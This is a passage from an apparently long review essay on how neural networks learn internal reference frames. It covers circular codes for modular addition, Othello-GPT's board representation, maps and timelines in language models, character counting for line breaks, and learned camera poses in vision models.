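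*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, suggests what the solutions have in common. The researchers trained networks with one to four layers on many moduli and found that each hidden unit specialises in waves of a single frequency. They also found that in networks with trainable embeddings or several layers, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of p. One circle is enough in principle, but the networks rarely learned a solution with only one.

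Circles do not always appear in the embeddings, the first-layer codes for the numbers. Among Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers that got every unseen sum right, 34 percent had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test for circles was strict because it required the first four principal components to be almost pure waves. An embedding with two circles of equal size could fail, because principal components can mix waves that have the same variance. Some of the networks that failed may therefore use a less tidy version of the circular code.

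### Why waves have the widest margin

A network could fit the whole table in many other ways. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that waves are the best of them in one respect. The margin here is the amount by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one, for weights of a fixed total size. Their network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit contributes

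(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are its three lists of weights. With at least 4(p − 1) units and the complete table as training data, every network with the widest possible margin has two properties. Each unit uses a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit.

Units specialise because a unit contributes more to the margin when it uses a single frequency. Each of the three lists can be written as a sum of waves. Leaving out constants, a unit's average contribution to the margin is the product of the three amplitudes at each frequency, summed over all frequencies. If the unit's squared amplitudes are limited to a total of 1, a unit that uses one frequency can have three amplitudes of 0.58, whose product is 0.19. If it splits the total evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude is 0.41 and the two products add up to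 only 0.14.

Different units should still use different frequencies, because the margin depends on the closest wrong answer. When all the frequencies count equally, the cosines for any wrong answer add up to exactly −½, so no wrong answer is closer than the others. Modulo 113, the right answer then scores 56.5 more than each of the 112 wrong ones.

The theorem does not cover incomplete tables, so it cannot explain grokking. It also describes the optimum under a special measure of weight size, so it does not prove that ordinary training reaches that optimum. But Morwani and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, and in most units about 90 percent of the power was at one frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies instead of all 56, which is consistent with McCracken and colleagues' finding about trainable embeddings.

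### A race between frequencies

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) follows gradient descent step by step, and its analysis starts from the training data instead of the finished network. For a given a, the right answer is always b shifted by a places. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift, changing only in phase. Wang and colleagues derive from this that each frequency in each hidden unit grows almost independently of the others when the weights start small.

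In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similar analysis shows how one frequency comes to dominate a unit. Each amplitude grows faster when the others at the same frequency are large, and when their phases line up. If the phases already match and all the amplitudes at one frequency equal x, then x grows at a rate proportional to x², so a small lead widens quickly. For example, if the rate is exactly x² and x starts at 0.10 for one frequency and 0.11 for another, then after 9 time units the first has reached 1 and the second 11.

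The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency wins in each unit. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units to add modulo 23, and each of the 11 possible frequencies won in at least one unit. The starting weights matter this much because the inputs use a separate symbol for each number, and such symbols contain every frequency in equal strength. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies inputs made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, for which the network learned the strongest wave first.

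Weight decay subtracts an amount proportional to x from the growth rate, which in the example becomes x² − λx, so an amplitude grows only if it starts above λ. With λ = 0.105, the frequency that started at 0.11 grows and the other decays to zero. Wang and colleagues tested weight decay on networks trained on 80 percent of the table, with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a network memorised all the training answers and got no unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it memorised the random answers but also generalised almost perfectly, and at 0.0005 it generalised without memorising them. At 0.001 it failed to learn.

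Researchers disagree about whether weight decay is necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or another form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without it, while the weights kept growing. Instabilities in adaptive optimisers such as Adam may explain this, because they can act as a hidden regulariser, a possibility Nanda and colleagues mention. Even if weight decay is unnecessary, it helps a great deal. In Power and colleagues' permutation task, it more than halved the data that networks needed compared with most other changes to training.

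There is less theory on how much of the addition table a network must see. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) treats this as a question of stability. In its analysis, the solution that generalises remains a local optimum with enough examples, even though part of the table is missing.

### What the task supplied

The designers gave these networks no circles, sines or ordering of the numbers. The targets were also separate symbols, whereas the place-cell targets in the grid-cell experiments already favoured a certain wavelength. The circular code is therefore one of the clearest cases of gradient descent finding an encoding scheme on its own.

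But the arbitrary symbols also made the code easier for gradient descent to find. With a separate weight for every number, a wave of any frequency is a list of p weights, and training only has to make that wave larger. When Tancik and colleagues tried to train the frequencies of their Fourier features, gradient descent had to change numbers inside the sines and cosines, and barely changed them.

The other major contribution was the symmetry of the task. If a + b = c modulo p, then adding 1 to both a and c gives another correct sum. This symmetry is exact and covers the entire table, which is rare in natural data. It is strong enough to override a common tendency of classifiers. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the usual theory of fully trained classifiers predicts that p classes will spread out evenly in p − 1 dimensions, but networks trained on modular addition arrange them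 around a circle in two dimensions.

The designers also chose the weight penalty and how much of the table to hide. In many of these networks, they used the same embedding for a and b, which built in the fact that their order doesn't matter.

### Number codes in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, without a complete addition table or an exact symmetry. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, all small models by 2026 standards, add numbers from 0 to 99. It found that they encode a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line that records the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 37, for example, is at 180 degrees on the circle of period 2, 144 degrees on the circle of period 5, 252 degrees on the circle of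 period 10, and 133.2 degrees on the circle of period 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed its activity in the middle of a sum. In 12 + 30, for example, they would replace the activity for 12 with the helix's approximation of the activity for 37, then measure how much the score of the new right answer, 67, went up. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own activity for the new number. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result isn't just due to the flexibility of the helix formula.

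Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention carries the two helices to the end of the sum, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this a clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the multiplication itself, and they say Nanda and colleagues did not isolate it either. They also found signs of other codes, since the helix did worse than an equal number of principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

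*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that each favour answers in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. This account and the clock account may partly describe the same units. A unit that takes input from the period-10 circle will favour answers with a particular last digit, so it looks like a heuristic when examined alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model combines.

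In the small networks, which add modulo a prime, all frequencies are equally useful, and the starting weights determine which ones a network uses. In language models, by contrast, the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 fit the decimal system in which people write numbers. This may help explain why *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found very similar, wave-like number embeddings in different models.

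Such waves are weak evidence of a learned calculation unless an intervention supports them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found the same periodic peaks in transformers, other language models, older word embeddings and even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Only some of the systems with these peaks encoded remainders cleanly. When the researchers removed information about which words and numbers occur together, probes for numerical properties became less accurate, but the peaks remained.

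## Boards, maps and positions inside sequence models (from 2022)

A language model learns by predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Its designers don't train it to reproduce coordinates, so a reference frame inside it is better evidence that gradient descent finds such frames on its own than one in a network trained on positions. The first detailed case was a small transformer that learned a board game from lists of moves.

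### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which player owns each tile.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every tile except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The network never received the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Othello has four possible opening moves,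 and when the researchers removed all training games that began with one of them, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of tiles wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained network. The trained network's activity therefore encoded the board's state, but apparently in a form that linear probes could not decode.

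To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one tile. They then counted the moves it predicted that were illegal on the altered board and the legal moves it missed. These errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The method worked equally well for boards that cannot occur in a legal game.

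### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong quantity. They trained linear probes to classify each tile as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. These probes were right 99.6 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with 75 percent for linear probes that classified tiles by black and white instead.

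The difference is a multiplication. If a disc's owner is 1 for the player about to move and −1 for the opponent, and the turn is 1 for black and −1 for white, then the disc's colour is the product of the two, with 1 for black and −1 for white. This is the parity problem with two inputs, which no weighted sum can solve. The score of 75 percent is about what a probe would get by recognising every empty tile and guessing the colour of the rest, since roughly half the tiles are empty over an average game.

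Li and colleagues had probed for colours because that is how people usually see the board. But Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent. A network that stored colours would need mirror-image rules for black's and white's moves, while one that stored "mine" and "yours" could use the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

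The new code made interventions much simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activity was enough to change a tile's owner, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors.

This player-centred frame applies to ownership but not to location. The designers supplied the locations as 60 separate symbols, and the probes had a separate output for each tile. Accurate probes therefore show that the network tracks labelled tiles, but not that it represents which tiles are neighbours. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights, neighbouring tiles formed a rough grid, but even an untrained network produced a jumbled version of it, so the grid is weak evidence of a learned layout.

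The training data also helped. When games consist of random legal moves, the best possible prediction gives every legal move an equal chance, so a network lowers its loss by learning exactly which moves are legal. Li and colleagues also trained a network on a set of about 140,000 championship games, part of which they held back for testing. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time, and the best nonlinear probes of its board got 9.4 percent of tiles wrong.

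### One rule or a thousand?

A later objection is that Othello-GPT works out the board using many rules that each cover a small part of it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on work from the summer of 2024, found many such rules. One is roughly "if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably the opponent's". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

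The researchers also looked at how the network decides which moves are legal. In three of the layers, neurons almost perfectly recognised 75.2 percent of the 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal somewhere on the board. Each of these neurons responded to patterns for a single target tile. This looks more like a table than a reference frame, which would let a network store the pattern "a line of yours ending in one of mine" once and apply it at any tile. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned only independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

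Readers of the report replied that a compact algorithm might not fit into this architecture. To work out which discs a move flips, a program needs the board as it was before the move, which depends on all the earlier flips. That can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also cannot send the finished board from a late layer back to an early layer for the next move. Readers also replied that a general rule would still have to run at every tile simultaneously, so separate copies may require little more. Even an ordinary program with loops looks like a long series of local checks while it runs.

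The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that the network has an internal board, because interventions on that board still change the predicted moves. But Othello-GPT is weaker evidence that gradient descent finds general spatial rules. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the full board became readable, so it doesn't always need the whole board. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network probably combines several methods.

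In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar board features. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model design, but it is still unclear whether the models use general rules.

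### Latitude, longitude and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps and timelines in Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and headlines through the models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from those activations.

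The table gives the probes' R² on names they had not trained on. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicted | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of a historical figure's death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
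| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced it.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has one direction of activity for "in Norway" and another for "in Kenya". A probe can learn to assign a latitude of 62 degrees to the first and 0 to the second. It will then place every town near the middle of its country, even though the model represents only each town's country.

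To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time and tried them on that country. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a town's true location than the town's own predicted location was, which would be 50 percent by chance. For Llama-2-70B, the error was 7.1 percent when the country was in the probe's training data and 16.4 percent when it was not. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5 to 11.9 percent. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could also have features for regions larger than a country.

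They also found single neurons whose activity followed latitude, longitude or date. When they fixed one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book had appeared. This is evidence that the model uses its encoding of time. A separate test would be needed to show that it also uses its map of places. Experiments on taxi routes have since shown that a model can make accurate predictions without having a consistent map.

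### How much of the map is in the word counts?

Neighbouring places tend to appear in text alongside the same words. A probe might therefore find a map in any record of which words occur together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and no network processes the name being tested. Barenholtz used the same kind of probe on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released:

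| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The first row uses GloVe vectors. The second gives the probe an advantage, because each vector belongs to an article that someone has already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which one a name refers to.

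Some of the words that carry this information are easy to interpret. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to those of American universities. African and Australian terms, along with "dengue", are closer to the names of southern places.

A high R² also doesn't require a detailed map. Barenholtz calculated that predicting each place's position as its country's average would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But the model does contain finer information, since these correlations were 0.55 and 0.53 after Barenholtz removed everything that indicated the country and trained a new probe on the rest.

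The probes failed to extrapolate to a continent missing from their training data. For Llama-2 and for every set of static vectors, their predictions were worse than always guessing that continent's average position.

### Why word counts make circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the shape of such codes from the counts themselves. They score two words, i and j, by

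M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is how often the words appear near each other and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. The score is 0 at the chance rate, 1 at three times that rate and −1 at a third of it. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately look for vectors whose products match these scores, where the product of two vectors means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results.

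As an invented example, suppose each season's name appears near itself at three times the chance rate, near the seasons next to it at the chance rate, and near the opposite season at a third of it. The scores are then 1, 0 and −1. The following vectors match all of them:

spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1).

The four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the method was not given that order. Rotating the circle by any angle leaves the products unchanged, so the counts determine its shape but not its axes.

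Karkada and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever evenly spaced words form a cycle and their score depends only on how far apart they are. The principal components are then sines and cosines, for the same reason that evenly spread place cells have plane waves as their components. In their formula for the months, the wave that repeats n times a year has a size proportional to

1/√(1 + σ²π²n²),

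where σ measures how slowly the score falls with separation, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first and the third about a third. The first wave forms the circle, and the smaller ones add ripples to it.

The theory also fits several real codes. Years of history don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. In vectors computed from Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years break the regular pattern. A model that scores pairs of US states only by the distance between them produced patterns similar to those in word vectors and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe can recover the coordinates because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, more precisely with each added wave.

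The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to 0, and the months still formed a circle in vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Other words, such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", also vary with the season, and their links to the months preserve the order. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not.

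*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often chords occur together stays roughly the same when all the chords move up or down in pitch or are turned upside down. This symmetry accounts for 82 percent of the variation in the co-occurrence counts, and a transformer trained on chord sequences has a matching geometry.

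The regularity in the text explains this result more than it weakens it as evidence of what gradient descent finds. A general method for predicting text produced codes that reflect distance and season, though nobody supplied a map or a calendar. The symmetry of the addition table played a similar role in modular addition. The designers supplied very little, since even shallow word-embedding models form these codes.

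The word counts weaken the inference from a decodable map to a model of the world that a network reasons with, because static vectors contain much of the same map without calculating anything. The theory covers only word embeddings. Language models also use context, for example to separate the month of May from the verb "may", and Karkada and colleagues don't explain this.

The theory may also explain why probes failed on continents left out of their training data. If coordinates lie along waves, the map is a curved sheet, so a linear probe fitted to one part won't fit the rest, even if the map is intact.

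### Positions in the text

A transformer also needs information about token order, because without it attention treats the input as an unordered collection. GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has a separate trainable vector for each of 1,024 positions, which it adds to the vector for the token at that position. The position vectors start out random, so nothing in them initially indicates that position 8 comes after position 7.

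*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* reported that the model's trained position vectors form a helix when plotted along their three main directions. The network had therefore learned which positions are close together. A reader suggested that a helix would make sense if something kept the vectors at a constant length. Gibson (2025) found that their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. This limited variation may help the network cope with a step that rescales its activity.

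The helix doesn't appear in every model that learns its position vectors. In the OPT family, the model with 350 million parameters shows similar waves, but the smallest and the larger ones don't. Some evidence also suggests that GPT-2 doesn't use the helix to find the previous token exactly, though that would be an obvious use for it. Most newer language models don't add position vectors. Many instead rotate the signals that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the designers supply a circular code from the start.

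Models like GPT can recover token order even without position vectors or rotations, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. The first token then gets all the attention at position 1, half at position 2 and a tenth at position 10. If the first token is a recognisable start marker, the network can work out the position from that token's share. Later positions are harder to tell apart, since the share falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0099 between positions 100 and 101. The architecture supplies the order by hiding later tokens, and training only has to find a way to read it. A transformer whose tokens can all attend to one another lacks this signal.

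### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how long lines usually are, and whether the next word will fit. Its input includes no character counts, because each token is an arbitrary symbol with no length attached.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In one example, each line holds at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break.

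A linear probe on an early layer could predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not seem to store the count as a single number. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. They also found ten features, or directions of activity, that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap and get wider at higher counts, and the researchers compare the features to place cells.

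Interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

The curve is a compromise that keeps the counts distinct in a few dimensions, with vectors of similar length. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Placing the counts on a straight line would either make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart or require very large activity for high counts. Packing many points into a few dimensions in this way produces ripples, which Gurnee and colleagues also see in GPT-2's position vectors.

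A curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. As a simplified example, put each count on a circle at 2 degrees per character. A line width of 50 is then at 100 degrees and a current count of 42 is at 84. If an attention head rotates the current count by 16 degrees, the two match exactly when 8 characters remain. The same rotation works for any width, so with 80 characters per line they match at a count of 72. The researchers found heads that do this with the real curves. Several heads use different offsets, because one alone might confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

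The model converts a position measured from the start of the line into one measured from its end, much as Zipser and Andersen's network converted between the retina and the head. But this model was trained only to predict the next token. The designers supplied attention and a lot of text, some of which happened to have fixed line widths. This makes the model one of the strongest examples of a network finding both a reference frame and a code for it. The result doesn't seem specific to Claude, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar character-count curve in Llama-3.1-8B. An ideal helix fitted that curve with an R² of 0.69, which rose to 0.73 after further training on line breaks.

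Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line by adding up rough estimates. Heads in the first layer use the last line break as an anchor, multiply the number of tokens since then by about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the result. The anchor can move by mistake. In lists of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a new count may need to start, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example about aluminum without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to both the "@@" and the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted that the line should end.

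## Cameras, objects and maps in vision models and navigating agents (from 2020)

Hinton and Hawkins wanted learners that look at objects and move among them to use reference frames. Since 2020, researchers have trained general-purpose networks, without capsules or built-in equivariance, on images, video and movement, and looked for such frames inside the networks. They have found good evidence that networks learn frames anchored to an image or a camera, but much weaker evidence for frames anchored to an object.

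### Rows and columns from a list of patches

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A 224×224-pixel image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, which enter the network as a list of 196. As in GPT-2, each place in the list has its own trainable vector. These vectors initially contain no information about the image's layout, such as that patch 16 lies directly below patch 2 or that patches 14 and 15 lie at opposite edges.

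After training on image classification, the model had similar vectors for patches close together in the image and for patches in the same row or column. With larger grids, the vectors sometimes formed waves. The exact pattern depended on the training settings.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried building in the grid, by giving each patch one vector for its row and another for its column. In a test with few labelled examples, this version classified 64.0 percent of images correctly, and the version with the plain list classified 64.2 percent correctly. The plain-list network had learned the layout well enough that supplying it didn't help. However, a network with no position information still got 61.4 percent right, so classification depends only a little on the layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a grid of 14 by 14 is small enough for any of these schemes to be easy to learn.

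The designers had fixed the grid, so each position in the list always corresponded to the same place in the image. The resulting reference frame is tied to the image, much like positions on the retina, so an object appears in different patches when the camera turns.

Vision transformers also needed more data than convolutional networks, which have the layout of the image built in. In one comparison between models of similar speed, the transformer did much worse after training on 9 million images but better after training on 90 million or more.

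### A map in a blind agent's memory

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents without sight, hearing or touch to navigate simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

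The agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all without noise and relative to its starting point, so it didn't need path integration as the networks in the grid-cell experiments did. It received no information about the walls, and could detect one only when it tried to move forward and its position didn't change as expected. Its memory was an LSTM, which was empty at the start of each trip.

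In houses they had not trained in, the agents reached the goal 95.1 percent of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9 percent, where 100 means always taking the shortest path and a failed trip counts as zero. A hand-written rule that follows walls scored 46.0 percent, even when told whether to turn left or right at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

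To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues gave the first agent's final memory to a second blind agent and trained it to make the same trip from the original starting point. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 percent. Part of the improvement over the first agent comes from leaving out trips on which the first agent had failed, which alone would raise the first agent's score to about 66 percent. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The agent given the trained memory scored about 13 points higher than either.

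The second agent skipped the first one's detours and sometimes cut across floor that the first had never visited. It did equally well on the return trip, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by taking the overlap between the predicted and true free space and dividing it by the total area the two covered. For example, two areas of 10 square metres that overlap by 5 score 5/15, or 33 percent. The average score was 32.5 percent for trained agents and 12.5 percent for untrained ones. Some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about houses. When an agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

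The designers supplied the coordinate frame, although they described the setup as having no bias towards mapping. Training added a record of where the agent could and couldn't walk within that frame. The reward also helped, because at each training step it measured how much closer the agent had come to the goal along the shortest walkable route, which the simulator worked out from the true floor plan.

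The variety of houses also mattered. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths there and failed completely in new houses. As in the cup example, the agent could learn either a table or a frame, and the training data determined which it learned.

Results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Floor plans produced from their memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained network's when scored by overlapping area (40.1 against 42.9 percent), but better when scored by a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8 against 53.1 percent). An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them, and Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps form only when the task has no easier solution.

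### Inferring where the camera was

Hinton's first capsules received the true shift between two images as an input. Later models infer the camera's movement from video. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *RayZer*, trained such a model on clips of static scenes, without camera labels.

The first part of RayZer takes all the frames of a clip and uses one as the reference. For each other frame, it outputs nine numbers, which a fixed formula turns into the camera's pose, meaning its rotation and shift relative to the reference camera. The second part builds a code for the scene from some of the frames. The third part uses this code and the pose of a frame that the second part did not use to predict that frame. The loss measures the difference between the predicted frame and the real one. Since information about the missing frame can reach the third part only through its pose, the model lowers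 the loss by making the pose informative about where the camera was.

On one set of real videos, RayZer's rendered images scored 24.36 decibels, compared with 23.69 for LVSM, a similar model that was given camera poses estimated by standard software. RayZer's squared error was therefore about 14 percent lower. On computer-generated objects with exact camera labels, LVSM scored higher, with 32.34 decibels to RayZer's 31.52.

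When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the frames during training, the model's score on real video fell from 24.36 to 20.56. They attribute the benefit of ordered frames to the frame numbers, which lead the model to give neighbouring frames similar poses.

### How a pose can cheat

A low loss does not guarantee that the pose variable describes the camera. Suppose a model has two frames taken 2 metres apart along a wall and has to draw the view from the midpoint. A variable that means "halfway between these two frames" works as well as one that means "1 metre along the wall". But if the same values are reused in another room, where the frames are 6 metres apart, the first gives the view from 3 metres and the second gives the view from 1 metre.

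Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, based a test on this. They infer the poses from one video, use them to draw views of a different scene, and check whether the camera follows the same path. This is an interchange intervention, as described earlier, in which the pose is transferred from one run to another. RayZer failed the test, as did RUST, an earlier model with no built-in geometry. Neither team had published its code, so Mitchel and colleagues rebuilt both models. RayZer's designers confirmed that the copy of their model was faithful, but the copy of RUST differed from the original in some details.

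A model can also take a shortcut by storing parts of the picture in the pose. If the pose variable has hundreds of numbers, it can encode colours and shapes from the missing frame, and the drawing network only has to decode them. RayZer's rigid poses can hold little of this information, but a few numbers are enough to specify a blend of two frames.

Mitchel and colleagues' own model, XFactor, has two safeguards. The drawing network starts from only one frame, so it cannot blend frames. Training also uses two altered copies of each pair of frames, with different parts of the image masked and the colours changed. The model infers the pose from one copy and uses it to draw the second frame of the other. The copies share the same camera movement but few pixels, so picture content hidden in the pose is of little use.

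The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time. The scores below are for one set of real videos. They run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely two camera paths agree, counting only errors under 20 degrees. The last column shows how well a probe could recover the true poses from the pose variable.

| Version | Path carries over to a new scene | Probe recovers the pose |
|---|---|---|
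| XFactor with one starting frame | 44.8 | 61.2 |
| No altered copies | 39.4 | 51.2 |
| No altered copies, pose limited to 16 numbers | 41.4 | 51.9 |
| No altered copies, rigid 3D pose and ray maps | 26.4 | 56.3 |
| Extra starting frame for the drawing network | 25.1 | 47.4 |
| Extra starting frame for both networks | 6.3 | 58.1 |

Poses carried over fairly well even without the altered copies, so the restriction to one starting frame accounted for most of the transfer. The last row shows that a probe can be misleading. The probe recovered the true poses nearly as well as it did for XFactor, even though the drawing network did not use the variable as a pose that works in any scene.

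### Does built-in geometry help?

Building in three-dimensional geometry helped in RayZer but not in XFactor. RayZer converts each pose into a map of the line of sight through each pixel, and its score fell from 24.36 to 22.73 without these ray maps. In XFactor, imposing rigid poses and ray maps made the poses transfer less well (see the table).

The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the model redraws a frame after inferring the pose from that same frame, and blending nearby frames can help with this. Mitchel and colleagues measured whether the pose means the same thing in a new scene.

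Built-in geometry can also make training harder. When Jiang and colleagues replaced RayZer's learned scene code with an explicit cloud of three-dimensional blobs, training failed to converge. In another test, they kept RayZer's pose network fixed and trained only a small probe on its output with true camera labels. On the real videos, the probe predicted 47.6 percent of rotations to within 10 degrees, compared with 39.3 percent for the same network trained from scratch on the labels.

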